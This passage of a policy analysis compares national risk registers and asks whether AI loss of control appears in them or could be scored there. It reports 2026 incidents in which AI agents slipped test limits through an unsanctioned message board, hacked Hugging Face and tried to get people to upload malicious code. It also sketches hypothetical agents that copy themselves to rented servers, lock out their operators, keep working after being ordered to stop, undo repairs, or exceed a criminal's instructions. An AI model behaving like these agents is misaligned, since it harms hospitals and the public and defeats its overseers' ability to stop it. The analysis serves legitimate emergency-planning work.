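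Kozlowskyj argues that the agencies have moved beyond asking what each adversary can do and now treat AI as a force that reshapes competition everywhere. Denmark's register gives AI a narrower role, as a tool for hackers. But the agencies still place AI within a contest between countries, and the danger is largely that the United States falls behind.

The assessment leaves out the use of AI for disinformation and election interference. Kozlowskyj considers this a significant omission, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) also notes it. Irish, Danish and Dutch officials all gave the subject a good deal of attention. The American omission may reflect policy more than evidence, since President Trump's 2025 order had already excluded policies on "misinformation" and "disinformation" from a review of infrastructure policy and sent them to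 a separate process on free speech and censorship.

### Adversaries and accidents

An intelligence assessment and a risk register serve different purposes, even when they describe the same danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a working model that divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Intelligence agencies mostly study threats, collecting information on what foreign governments, terrorists and criminals want and are able to do. A risk register starts from an event, whatever its cause.

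An all-hazards register would cover a power failure across Texas whether foreign hackers used AI to break into the control systems or a grid operator's own AI system caused it by mistake. The attack would also belong in a threat assessment, but the accident involves no adversary to assess.

A misaligned system is even harder for an intelligence agency to deal with, because it would have no foreign sponsor and might belong to an American company. The Federation of American Scientists considers AI as a source of threat under the headings of capability, intent and control. Control matters most here, because agencies usually ask what an adversary will do and seldom ask whether anyone still controls it.

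In the Annual Threat Assessment, US agencies were describing rivals, and Wang describes the report as covering the coming year. Denmark's register, for example, looks about five years ahead. AI's greater prominence in the US report is therefore not evidence that the United States takes AI accidents more seriously than Denmark does.

### Thirty years and six catastrophes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks, including accidents, over the next 30 years. Catastrophic risks are those that could seriously set back human civilisation, and existential risks are those that could end it. The officials commissioned the work from a research centre that RAND runs for the homeland security department.

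RAND (2024) assessed six dangers, only some of which require an adversary: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. It treats AI, like supervolcanoes, as a hazard in its own right, whereas the threat assessment and the Australian infrastructure review do not.

RAND's chapter on AI also treats AI as an amplifier. It considers how AI might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, then how it might disrupt social, economic, governance and infrastructure systems. The last outcome it considers is "global human disempowerment", in which people lose their power over the future. This is close to an extreme and lasting loss of control. The chapter separately discusses uncertainty about the size and timing of the risk, and the difficulty of detecting and correcting errors in AI systems.

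This assessment is the clearest official American recognition that AI could be dangerous without an adversary, but it does not replace a register. It excludes dangerous but local AI failures, such as one that shuts a state's hospitals for three days, because they fall far below the scale of a global catastrophe. A planner would also struggle to use its 30-year horizon to decide what to buy next year. The law does connect the assessment to planning because, as Global Shield Australia notes, it requires the government to update federal emergency plans to protect civilians in catastrophic incidents.

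Another American exercise dealt with smaller failures. Under an October 2023 order by President Biden, federal agencies assessed the risks of AI in 16 infrastructure sectors and one subsector. Guidance from the Department of Homeland Security gave them three categories: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The third covers malfunctions and unintended behaviour, so it could include accidents and some misaligned systems.

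The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed all 17 assessments in December 2024. Most described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one estimated likelihood, and none combined likelihood and impact into a level of risk. Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, among other things, and GAO found gaps in the department's guidance. Because this was a rushed first attempt, its shortcomings are limited evidence about whether AI risks can be scored. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, which removed its requirement for annual updates.

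### No register, a secret register or a register without AI

Readers in three quite different situations may all fail to find AI on a public list of national risks.

Australia has no comparable public register. Nobody at the centre of government has had to decide whether AI ranks above or below a pandemic, so the lack of a ranking is not evidence of how worried officials are. With no decision to criticise, outsiders can only ask for an assessment, as Hunter, Sepasspour and Global Shield Australia do.

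When a register is classified, officials may have already decided how to rate a risk without telling the public. Britain is partly in this position, since officials withhold some of their assessment and cover loss of control in a separate register of AI risks. The American sector assessments were similar in a small way, because the GAO withheld the names of the sectors behind its findings on the grounds that the material might be sensitive. In these cases, the useful request is for officials to publish their assessment, or at least a summary that shows whether they considered a risk and how they rated it. An emergency planner with security clearance may already have access to this information.

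The omission of AI is easiest to examine when the register is published. Britain's list of acute risks has no AI event, but anyone can read its rules, find comparable entries and argue that an AI scenario would qualify. The omission is also some evidence of what officials decided, even when they do not explain it.

The United States had not finished a register in June 2026, and it may not publish one when it does. The 2025 order told the White House to publish the resilience strategy but only to develop the register, so officials could comply and still keep the register secret. If they publish it and interpret "natural and malign" strictly, it will cover AI-assisted attacks but not AI accidents.

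## Whether autonomous or misaligned systems appear

A government can write a good deal about AI without considering whether people might lose control of it. British officials gave AI four pages in the Chronic Risks Analysis and did not raise the possibility, while the Dutch intelligence agencies raised it in one paragraph of a longer study. To compare countries, it helps to look at how much officials have written about loss of control itself. There are four degrees of presence:

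- Not mentioned: officials may discuss AI, but only as a tool, a target or an economic change.
- Named: officials refer to the possibility, in those words or others, without describing how it would happen. "Future AI systems may evade human control" would be enough.
- Described in a scenario: officials set out what the system does, what it disrupts and for how long. For example, an AI agent that manages hospital appointments copies itself to rented servers, locks out its operators and keeps cancelling operations for nine days.
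- Scored: officials also rate the scenario, for example at a 1–5% likelihood over five years with a moderate impact.

The degrees measure how much detail a register gives about a risk, not how worried the government is. The Dutch agencies named loss of control mainly to say that it was very unlikely, and a scored scenario could end up in the bottom corner of a risk matrix. Detail is still useful because other people can check it. A hospital manager can dispute the nine-day figure but can do very little with the phrase "may evade human control".

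Autonomous systems appear more often than misaligned ones. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre warns about AI agents with access to sensitive databases, and Australia's home affairs department lists "agentic" AI among the new risks to infrastructure. An agent can work alone for days and still stop when its operator tells it to, so a warning about agents is not necessarily about loss of control.

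### Emergencies that resemble loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, but separates it from ordinary reliability problems and from malicious use. Registers already cover several emergencies in which computers do harm while people struggle to respond. These count as loss of control if the people in charge of the system can no longer correct, constrain or stop it.

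In a software outage, engineers can usually make repairs without the software acting to stop them. This was true of the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, even though it left them with a huge number of computers to repair.

The same is true of most AI faults in infrastructure. Suppose a water company's AI system adds too much chlorine because a sensor has drifted. Staff notice, switch to manual control and warn customers. People may fall ill and the company may face prosecution, but the staff could override the system as soon as they saw the problem.

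Many people object to autonomous weapons because they can kill without anyone approving each strike. But a drone that chooses its targets inside an area a commander has marked out is doing what the commander ordered, so a planner would treat the strike as an armed attack. If the drone ignored an order to return and attacked somewhere else, that would be a loss of control.

In an AI-assisted cyber attack, the attacker can still stop the software, so the police have someone to arrest and the victims have someone to negotiate with. The victims cannot stop the software themselves, but that is true of any successful cyber attack.

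An agent could escape for an hour and damage nothing, so the amount of harm does not determine whether control has been lost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* therefore sorts cases by how severe and how lasting they are. "Deviation" covers events too small to reach the economic threshold that US agencies have used for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The bounded category is the most useful for a national register, because deviations are too small to need a central government response and no response would be possible after extinction.

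The incidents of summer 2026 would probably count as deviations. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons technology committee, reports that in July several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Narayan told Parliament that in some of the summer's incidents, agents also tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

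The operators had failed to constrain these agents but could still stop them. When the AI Security Institute detected an incident of its own, it halted all the relevant activity. The Cabinet Office has since promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, which would help officials learn from events of this size.

### An agent that goes further than the criminal wanted

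Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to lock the files of one private clinic and demand a ransom. The agent discovers that the clinic shares a software supplier with 60 hospitals. It breaks into the supplier and locks the hospitals' files too, because more victims should bring in more money.

The attack begins as misuse. When the agent goes beyond its instructions, it is also a misaligned system, though not yet out of control. The criminal, alarmed by the police attention, might tell it to stop, and it might obey. The criminal loses control if the agent carries on anyway, or if it has copied itself to computers the criminal cannot find.

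If no one controlled the agent any longer, the emergency would continue even if police arrested the criminal or the hospitals paid the ransom. Defenders would have to remove the agent from each computer, as they do with a self-spreading virus. Unlike a virus, which usually repeats a few fixed methods, the agent could look for new ones.

In the first hours, nobody outside the criminal's circle would know which of these things had happened. Officials could reasonably treat it as a cyber attack, and their cyber attack plans would help the hospitals. But a register that describes only ordinary ransomware does not include loss of control, even if both would harm the same hospitals.

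### A faulty update that stops services nationwide

Suppose pharmacies, ambulance services and benefits offices all use the same AI system, and overnight its supplier releases a new version that rejects every date of birth before 1960. In the morning, pensioners cannot collect their medicines or money, and ambulance crews cannot open patients' records.

This is an outage, though it might well look like a machine out of control on the evening news. The engineers know they need to restore the previous version, and nothing in the system prevents them from doing so. They remain in control even if the work takes four days.

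The answer changes if the system undoes the repair. For instance, a system with permission to manage its own updates might treat the older version as a fault to correct. This does not require a hostile aim. Apollo's playbook includes "pure malfunctions", as well as misalignment, among the possible triggers of a loss of control. An official who asked only about the system's aims would miss such a case.

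A harder case is one in which ministers can switch the system off, but nobody remembers how to dispatch ambulances without it. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. Loss of control is passive when people stop overseeing AI properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or too opaque, or because they trust it too much. It is active when the system undermines human control. The ambulance case is close to the passive kind, but whether control has been lost depends on how much harm a shutdown can cause before ministers no longer count as able to stop the system. Reasonable officials could disagree about that.

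### The British register of AI risks

A government can assess loss of control without listing it in its national risk register. The clearest evidence is a written answer of 25 February 2026. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say whether it would, but replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios. None of the additions that officials have named in the July edition covers loss-of-control scenarios.

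British officials had therefore considered the risk and written something down, so it is hard to attribute the missing entry to oversight or to the subject being too vague to describe. It is unclear from the answer whether anyone has rated the scenarios, which could be a paragraph each or detailed enough for a panel of experts to score.

Most of what the public knows about the AI risk register comes from a few parliamentary answers. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said in December 2024 that the department had introduced it in 2023. The Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, maintains it. The register lists individual risks to national security, the economy and society, and Jarvis's answer also mentions defence.

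In February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, said that the team assesses the risks, monitors them and identifies their owners across government. The department would handle measures involving several owners. Each risk in the National Risk Register also has an owner. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it with the team, so some of the team's information may come from officials who use AI in their own services.

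The previous government promised to publish the AI risk register. When an MP asked in 2024 how many risks were on it, the department did not give a number but said that publication would begin that spring, according to an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business. After the general election in July, the new government was more cautious. In December, Vallance said only that it was considering how best to engage the public on AI risks.

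No public version seems to have appeared since. The central team can read the register, and risk owners can presumably see at least their own parts. Nothing in the answers suggests that MPs, local emergency planners or companies have access. It is also unclear from the answers how many loss-of-control scenarios there are, who owns them and whether the team uses the same scales as the National Risk Register.

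It is unclear which department now holds the AI risk register. In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide the technology department's functions among other departments, according to the UK government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). Responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The register probably moved with it. If so, the Cabinet Office is now involved in both registers, and it would be harder to argue that loss of control is another department's responsibility.

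#### The answers of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Narayan answered several more questions about advanced AI, including one about the mechanisms that coordinate government-wide preparations for loss of control. He replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and described research, but did not name a committee, a plan or an exercise. The AI Security Institute studies capabilities that could help AI evade human control, and whether models tend to take misaligned actions. It also supports the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for work on systems that do what people intend.

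Narayan was also asked how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. He gave the same reply word for word, which included no definition. When asked whether the modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate, he explained what the institute does but did not say whether the modelling was adequate. He said a little more about the government's wider assessment, explaining that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress and that the institute's work covers autonomous capabilities.

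The minister could have said more about coordination, since the House of Lords Library had already described the Central AI Risk Function as working with the institute to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. The minister's silence is poor evidence that no coordination existed, though having a team that tracks risks does not mean there was a plan for an emergency.

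Loss of control has no shared definition, so two departments could both report that they had covered it and mean different things. According to the same briefing, the government had commissioned RAND to study preparedness for loss of control, and in July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear, shared definition and on criteria for detecting an incident.

The Cabinet Office's October press release briefly describes the risk as one in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This clearly covers an agent that hides from its operators, but not an ambulance service that cannot manage without its AI system, because that system has not evaded oversight.

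### What outsiders can infer from silence

The omission of a risk from an assessment is informative only if officials who took the risk seriously would probably have mentioned it. Denmark's civil resilience agency wrote about accidents as well as attacks, so its omission of misaligned systems is stronger evidence than the same omission from a purely military assessment would be. The US Annual Threat Assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) is mainly about rivals, so its omission of accidents is weak evidence of how worried the agencies are about them.

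The Dutch network finished its analysis in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so its omission of autonomous or misaligned systems is weak evidence of what its members think now.

The lack of an announced British entry in July 2026 is more informative, because officials knew about the risk and had scenarios for it. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had said publicly that his organisation needed to think about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Mohamed had asked his question only five months before the new edition. The Cabinet Office also released a progress report on resilience on the same day as the register, and its paragraph on AI covers the economy, jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and deepfakes.

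The classified National Security Risk Assessment may include loss of control even though the public register does not. The UK government withholds some highly sensitive areas from the public register, but its guide mentions them in a passage about conflict and global instability, so they are more likely to be military scenarios. Ministers discuss loss of control openly in Parliament and in press releases, so it would be odd to keep the subject itself secret. The government might still withhold a scenario that identified a particular weakness in the banking system.

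Jarvis's answer is slight evidence that the classified assessment has no such entry, since he pointed to the technology department's register instead. But a minister who could not reveal a classified entry might give the same answer.

A public entry on a chronic risk may not show that the government has also assessed that risk elsewhere. Biodiversity loss, like AI, is a chronic risk with a published, unscored entry. That entry did not disclose that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had separately examined biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse as a threat to national security. In a June 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the MP Adrian Ramsay said the government had released the committee's assessment in January, in redacted form, only after a freedom of information request from Green Alliance, an environmental charity.

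A comparable assessment of AI may or may not exist. Someone could request the AI risk register in the same way, although the government might refuse on security grounds or remove the scenarios that matter most.

Ministers may still be concerned about a risk that has no entry. On 1 December 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, possibly without human involvement. He wanted urgent international agreement on it. The published risk assessments contain little about the risk he described in his speech.

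### The countries compared

The table shows the highest degree to which autonomous or misaligned systems are known to appear in each assessment. Where officials have published only a list of risks, or the evidence comes from summaries, the entry is based only on that list or those summaries.

| Assessment | Date | Placement of AI | Presence of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, National Risk Register | July 2026 | Chronic risk; also makes cyber attacks easier | Not mentioned among the additions that officials have named |
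| UK, Chronic Risks Analysis | July 2025 | Entry of its own, unscored | Not mentioned in the AI entry |
| UK, AI risk register (unpublished) | Begun in 2023 | Subject of the whole register | Described in scenarios, according to Jarvis; any scores are unknown |
| Netherlands, government-wide analysis | 2022 | Slow-building threat, as a tool for cyber attacks | Not mentioned in the main report |
| Netherlands, intelligence agencies' study of AI | December 2024 | Strengthens existing threats | Named, with a chance the agencies call "very small" |
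| Netherlands, international security strategy | June 2026 | Source of several security risks | Named, as a question about human control |
| Ireland, emergency assessment | March 2024 | No AI event among the top-rated risks | Not mentioned among the top-rated risks |
| Ireland, strategic overview | September 2024 | Entry shared with other technologies, unscored | Not mentioned in the list of risk titles |
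| Denmark, national register | April 2025 | Amplifier, as a tool of hackers and hostile states | Not mentioned in the passages on AI |
| Australia, infrastructure review | 2025 | One of five cyber risks, rated without numbers | Not mentioned among the charted risks |
| US, Annual Threat Assessment | March 2026 | Field of competition between countries | Not mentioned in press and think-tank summaries |
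| US, catastrophic risk assessment by RAND | 2024 | Hazard of its own and amplifier | Described, at least as the outcome "global human disempowerment" |

The table leaves out Finland, Norway and Estonia, because their published rules show only where such a risk could go.

No government in the table is known to have scored loss of control. The closest equivalent is an unofficial Australian survey by Good Ancestors.

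Whether a document includes loss of control seems to depend more on its type than its date, as with the placement of AI. RAND and the Dutch agencies wrote about loss of control in 2024, but several later assessments leave it out. Every document in the table that includes it is a special study, a foreign policy strategy or a register devoted to AI, and none is a regular assessment that covers AI alongside floods and pandemics.

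## Whether loss of control could be scored as an acute risk

No government appears to have scored loss of control, but Britain and the Netherlands publish their scoring rules, so anyone can try to apply them. An acute entry would depend on four claims:

1. Loss of control could happen as a discrete event.
2. Officials could write a plausible worst case.
3. Assessors could estimate its likelihood.
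4. The harm would be large enough to matter nationally.

A sceptic can object to each of them, most easily to the third, because experts disagree so widely about the likelihood. But the registers already contain entries with much the same problem.

### The British and Dutch scales

Both countries rate likelihood in five steps, which the British number from 1 to 5 and the Dutch letter from A to E.

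| Step | UK: chance within the period | Netherlands: chance within five years | Dutch verbal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / A | Under 0.2% | Under 0.05% | No concrete indications, and experts do not consider the scenario imaginable |
| 2 / B | 0.2–1% | 0.05–0.5% | No concrete indications, but somewhat imaginable |
| 3 / C | 1–5% | 0.5–5% | No concrete indications, but imaginable |
| 4 / D | 5–25% | 5–50% | Very imaginable, with some indications that it will really happen |
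| 5 / E | Over 25% | 50–100% | Concrete indications that someone could carry it out |

The British percentages cover five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones. The Dutch percentages cover five years for both, although analysts may choose another period if they explain why.

The verbal test comes from the *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the scoring manual of the Dutch Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid. Analysts use percentages for non-malicious scenarios, such as floods, and the verbal test for malicious ones, such as terrorist attacks.

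The highest band on the British likelihood scale starts at only 25% because, according to the UK Government, every risk in its assessment is relatively unlikely. The register also uses the terms of British intelligence analysts, who call anything up to 5% a "remote chance" and 5–25% "highly unlikely".

For impact, deaths and costs are the easiest measures to compare.

| Step | UK deaths | UK cost | Dutch deaths | Dutch cost |
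|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / A | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Under 10 | Under €50 million |
| 2 / B | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 10–100 | €50–500 million |
| 3 / C | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 100–1,000 | €500 million–5 billion |
| 4 / D | 201–1,000 | Billions | 1,000–10,000 | €5–50 billion |
| 5 / E | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion |

British assessors score each of their seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combine the results. Dutch experts use 18 criteria, including damage to nature and to the democratic rule of law. Britain would label an accident that killed 1,500 people "catastrophic", its highest level, while the Netherlands would label it only "very serious".

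### A discrete event

An acute risk has to be discrete and time-bound. A system's sudden escape over a weekend would be discrete, but a gradual loss of control is not, because nobody could name the day the emergency began.

The existing entry closest to loss of control may be the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory. The release takes a moment, but the resulting outbreak could last for months. British officials still scored the risk, and in 2025 they gave it a likelihood below 0.2% and a limited impact.

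The "time-bound" requirement is harder to satisfy. If nobody could ever stop the system, the event would have no end, and emergency planners would have no recovery to plan for. Officials could avoid this problem by scoring a scenario in which the system is difficult but possible to contain. The event would not have to be short. A pandemic is an acute risk, even though the UK government's 2026 guide expects one to increase demand on health and care services for several years.

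The gradual form could also be scored. Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid explains in its manual how to estimate the likelihood of a slow-building threat. Analysts describe how the threat would develop and what the government would do about it, then choose a five-year period, which can begin decades from now. They can also compare several periods. The network had this method in 2022 but decided not to score any slow-building threats that year.

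### A plausible worst case

British planners exclude highly unlikely extremes from a reasonable worst case, which can make it hard to write one about AI. Officials can dismiss a dramatic scenario as too extreme, while a milder one starts to look like an ordinary IT failure, which already has an entry in the register.

Two British entries show that officials can write a scenario for a risk without a close precedent. One is "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen. The government assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and rates the impact as catastrophic and the likelihood as 5–25%. The other is a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by miscalculation, but the 2026 matrix rates the impact as significant and the likelihood as 1–5%.

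Disease X is an imperfect comparison for loss of control because there have been many pandemics, so planners know roughly how one spreads. For AI, they would have to combine evidence from cyber attacks and outages, which show what happens when hospitals lose their computers, with incidents in testing, which show how an agent might behave.

Here is an invented scenario of a suitable size. A company runs an AI agent that repairs software for hospital suppliers. After an upgrade, the agent copies itself to rented servers in several countries and keeps altering patient records as part of its repair work after the company orders it to stop. When engineers clean one hospital's systems, another copy breaks in. Forty-five hospitals work on paper for 12 days, until cloud companies find the last server. Ninety people die because their treatment comes too late, and the incident costs £600 million.

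That scenario gives specific numbers so that people can dispute them. According to the older methodology paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, departments agree on a worst case and then fill in a spreadsheet, and the same impact criteria apply to all risks. An official can enter 45 hospitals, 12 days and 90 deaths, but would have to leave most of the fields blank if the scenario were only "AI might evade human oversight".

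### A likelihood without a track record

Statisticians estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river levels, but nobody has a comparable record of national emergencies caused by an AI system that people could not stop.

The Dutch manual treats this as a normal difficulty. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid studies incidents that could disrupt society, so it expects to lack reliable case histories for a large share of its scenarios. In those cases, analysts combine incomplete data with expert opinion, trends and threat analyses.

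Experts also estimate the chance of any event of the same kind as the scenario, not of the exact story. In the manual's example, a particular terrorist group murders a particular person at a particular place, and experts would estimate the chance that any group of that kind murders any well-known Dutch person. For AI, this answers the complaint that a detailed scenario is absurdly improbable, because experts would estimate the chance of any loss of control with similarly serious consequences, whether it began in hospital software or at a bank.

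The manual recommends an event tree, which breaks a scenario into steps. Its example is a solar storm that permanently disables some satellites and disrupts navigation and communications. In the table below, three imaginary panels apply the same technique to an AI agent over five years. Each percentage assumes that the previous step has happened.

| Step | Sceptical panel | Middle panel | Worried panel |
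|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes to outside computers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody contains it within a day | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| It disrupts essential services for a week or more | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| All three happen | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |
| UK score | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dutch class | B | C | D |

The worried panel's final figure is 200 times the sceptical panel's, although no single step differs by more than a factor of ten. The event tree shows that the panels disagree most about whether anyone could contain the agent on the first day. It does not settle the disagreement, but an exercise could provide some evidence about first-day containment.

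### What to do when experts disagree

Real experts disagree at least as much as the imaginary panels. In the Australian survey by Good Ancestors, the median estimate of the chance of harm from loss of control within five years was 10–20%, but almost a fifth of participants put it above 50%. The Dutch intelligence agencies called the chance that AI will ever gain control over people "very small". The House of Lords Library considers both the likelihood and the impact of loss of control uncertain. Speaking for the government in November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, but said the possibility must be taken seriously.

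Some of these people are answering different questions. A system is much less likely to seize lasting power over people than to cause A$20 million of damage.

But much of the disagreement is real, and more facts may not resolve it quickly. For example, a sceptic can point out that the incidents of summer 2026 all arose in testing or development and were almost certainly preventable. A more worried expert can reply that agents got around their limits in ways their operators had not expected, and that their skills are improving quickly. Both are right about the incidents, but they disagree about whether safeguards will improve as fast as the agents do.

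A panel's score can also depend on how it combines its experts' estimates. Suppose half the experts say 0.1% and half say 20%. Two averaging methods, neither of them obviously wrong, give different scores on the British scale. The ordinary average is about 10%, which scores 4. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes use for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 1.4%, which scores 3.

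Dutch experts record an expected likelihood, a lower bound and an upper bound for each scenario. The bounds can reflect differences of opinion as well as poor data. British officials show similar uncertainty with lines extending from a risk's dot on the matrix. An AI entry would need long lines, as the entry for digital resilience failure already does.

If the uncertainty line crossed the whole matrix, nobody could use the entry to decide whether AI deserves more attention than drought, but a planner could still use the scenario to find out how long a hospital can operate using paper records.

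### From five years to two

The Australian estimate is the only one of these with numbers that fit a register's scale. Its figure of 10–20% over five years falls within the British 5–25% band, so a non-malicious loss of control would score 4 for likelihood. The Strategist calls this "far from a remote chance", although British intelligence analysts would still call it highly unlikely.

For a malicious risk, assessors look only two years ahead, so they would have to convert the estimate. If the chance of the event is the same at every moment, the formula is:

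p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₅)^(2/5)

Here p₅ is the chance of the event within five years and p₂ the chance within two. If p₅ is 10%, the chance of five years without the event is 90%. Raising 0.9 to the power of two-fifths gives 0.959, the chance of two years without it, so p₂ is about 4.1%. A five-year estimate of 20% becomes 8.5% over two years.

The range of 4.1–8.5% crosses the boundary between scores 3 and 4. A five-year estimate between 5% and about 12% scores 4 if officials classify the risk as non-malicious and 3 if they classify it as malicious.

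The chance may not stay constant, since both AI systems and their safeguards are changing. If the rate doubles every year, the risks in the five years are in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31. The last two years account for 24 of those 31 parts and the first two for only 3, so the exponent changes from 2/5 to 3/31.

| Chance within five years | First two years, constant rate | First two years, rate doubling every year | Last two years, rate doubling every year |
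|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% (score 3) | 1.0% (score 3) | 7.8% (score 4) |
| 20% | 8.5% (score 4) | 2.1% (score 3) | 15.9% (score 4) |

The scores in the final column apply only if the event has not already happened. If the rate is rising, the whole range scores 3 today and 4 three years later, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed. If safeguards improved faster than the systems, more of the risk would fall in the first two years and the pattern would reverse.

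A government therefore has to rescore the risk regularly. British officials can do so whenever the evidence changes. In the Netherlands, by contrast, rescoring was harder in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine just after the Dutch network's experts had finished scoring. The network, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, acknowledged that the invasion affected the likelihood of several scenarios, but it kept the scores because the experts would have had to validate and rate those scenarios again. Its analysis was still the official framework four years later.

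### Malicious or non-malicious?

The UK Government describes malicious risks as threats from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". An AI agent that damages hospital records while trying to repair them does not fit that description. Officials would probably classify the damage as an accident and assess the risk over the next five years.

The UK Government says it assesses non-malicious risks over five years because officials can do so with confidence. Few people would claim such confidence about what AI agents will be able to do in five years, and AI changes at least as quickly as terrorism, which officials assess only two years ahead. A two-year estimate might therefore be more reliable, even for an accidental loss of control.

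The malicious method could also suit a misaligned AI system, despite its name. Assessors could adapt their usual questions about attackers and targets by asking whether the system tends to work around restrictions, whether it has the skills to do so, and whether anyone could stop it. The AI Security Institute already studies the first two questions.

Officials could publish both figures. They would have to choose one to plot on the matrix, but readers would see how much the choice matters.

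### When the Dutch number and the Dutch words disagree

Dutch experts look five years ahead in either case, but the label changes the kind of evidence they use.

For a non-malicious scenario, an estimate of 10–20% falls in class D. The manual also divides most classes into three parts, and this estimate would be in the middle part of D (10–25%).

If the experts called the scenario malicious, for example because a criminal had released the agent, they would use the verbal test. They would choose class C, which corresponds to 0.5–5%, if they found an escape imaginable but saw no concrete indications that one was coming. They could choose C even if they believed the chance was 15%, because the test is based on signs of a coming attack. That suits terrorism, where the intelligence services might intercept a message or find explosives, but there might be no warning that an investigator would recognise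 before an AI system escaped.

The experts then adjust the class for vulnerability. They raise it by one if the target has little or no resistance and lower it by one if resistance is high. For computer systems, the manual's signs of high vulnerability include poor backups, too few staff and no emergency plan. A scenario in class C could move to B at a well-defended bank and to D at a poorly protected hospital. If the experts decided that the incidents of summer 2026 were "some indications" of a real escape, they would start from D, and a vulnerable target would raise the scenario to E, which means a chance of at least 50%, far more than the original estimate.

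An expert panel could avoid some of this by also writing down a percentage, even for a malicious scenario. The panel would then need to explain any large gap between the percentage and the words.

### An impact above the threshold

The UK Government includes a risk in its risk register only if it would have a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at a national level, but it does not publish a minimum number of deaths. The threshold cannot be very high, because the 2025 matrix includes earthquakes, whose impact is rated as minor.

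The invented hospital scenario would pass fairly easily. Ninety deaths and £600 million each score 3, or "moderate", on the British scale. The new scenario for a cyber attack on data infrastructure has the same rating and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, allows for up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties.

The Dutch Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid considers society disrupted if a scenario reaches class C for at least one of the six national interests. If the same emergency happened in the Netherlands and cost €600 million, the 90 deaths would be only class B, but the cost would be class C, so society would count as disrupted. At €400 million, the emergency would fall short on both measures, although it might still qualify on another, such as the disruption of daily life.

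Under one Dutch criterion, experts score unwanted access to important computer systems as a loss of control over the country's digital space, whatever the intruder does there. They raise the score by one class if the attacker has an ideological or geopolitical aim. An AI agent that broke in to obtain more computing power would probably have neither aim, so its intrusion could score one class lower than an identical one by a foreign state.

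The main objection is that no AI system has yet caused harm on this scale by escaping control, so whoever writes a scenario can choose any number of deaths. That is true, but a scenario with more deaths should receive a lower likelihood, because assessors rate the chance that the event happens with the consequences described. The 10–20% estimate is for any harm above about nine deaths or A$20 million. If the same experts were asked about 90 deaths, they could not consistently give a higher figure, and most would presumably give a lower one.

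The survey's labels can mislead because they differ from the British scale. The survey classes nine deaths as "moderate" harm, while the British scale classes them as "limited", one step lower. In the 2025 register, the 5–25% likelihood column includes both the failure of a major social care provider, in the limited impact row, and a pandemic, in the catastrophic row. An estimate of 10–20% puts loss of control in that column, but the estimate alone is no reason to put it in the same row as the pandemic.

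Officials can also be badly wrong about the impact of a familiar risk. In the 2025 edition, they rated the water supply failure as minor, the lowest impact level, and they now rate it as catastrophic, the highest. An AI entry could need an equally large correction, but the example suggests that officials publish scores without waiting for certainty.

### The ceiling

The impact scales give all disasters above a certain size the same score. In the Netherlands, the top class starts at 10,000 deaths or €50 billion in costs, so a flood that killed 11,000 people would have the same impact score as an AI disaster that killed a million. In the UK, the top score for fatalities starts at 1,001 deaths, so a pandemic that killed that many people would get the same fatality score as Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people there.

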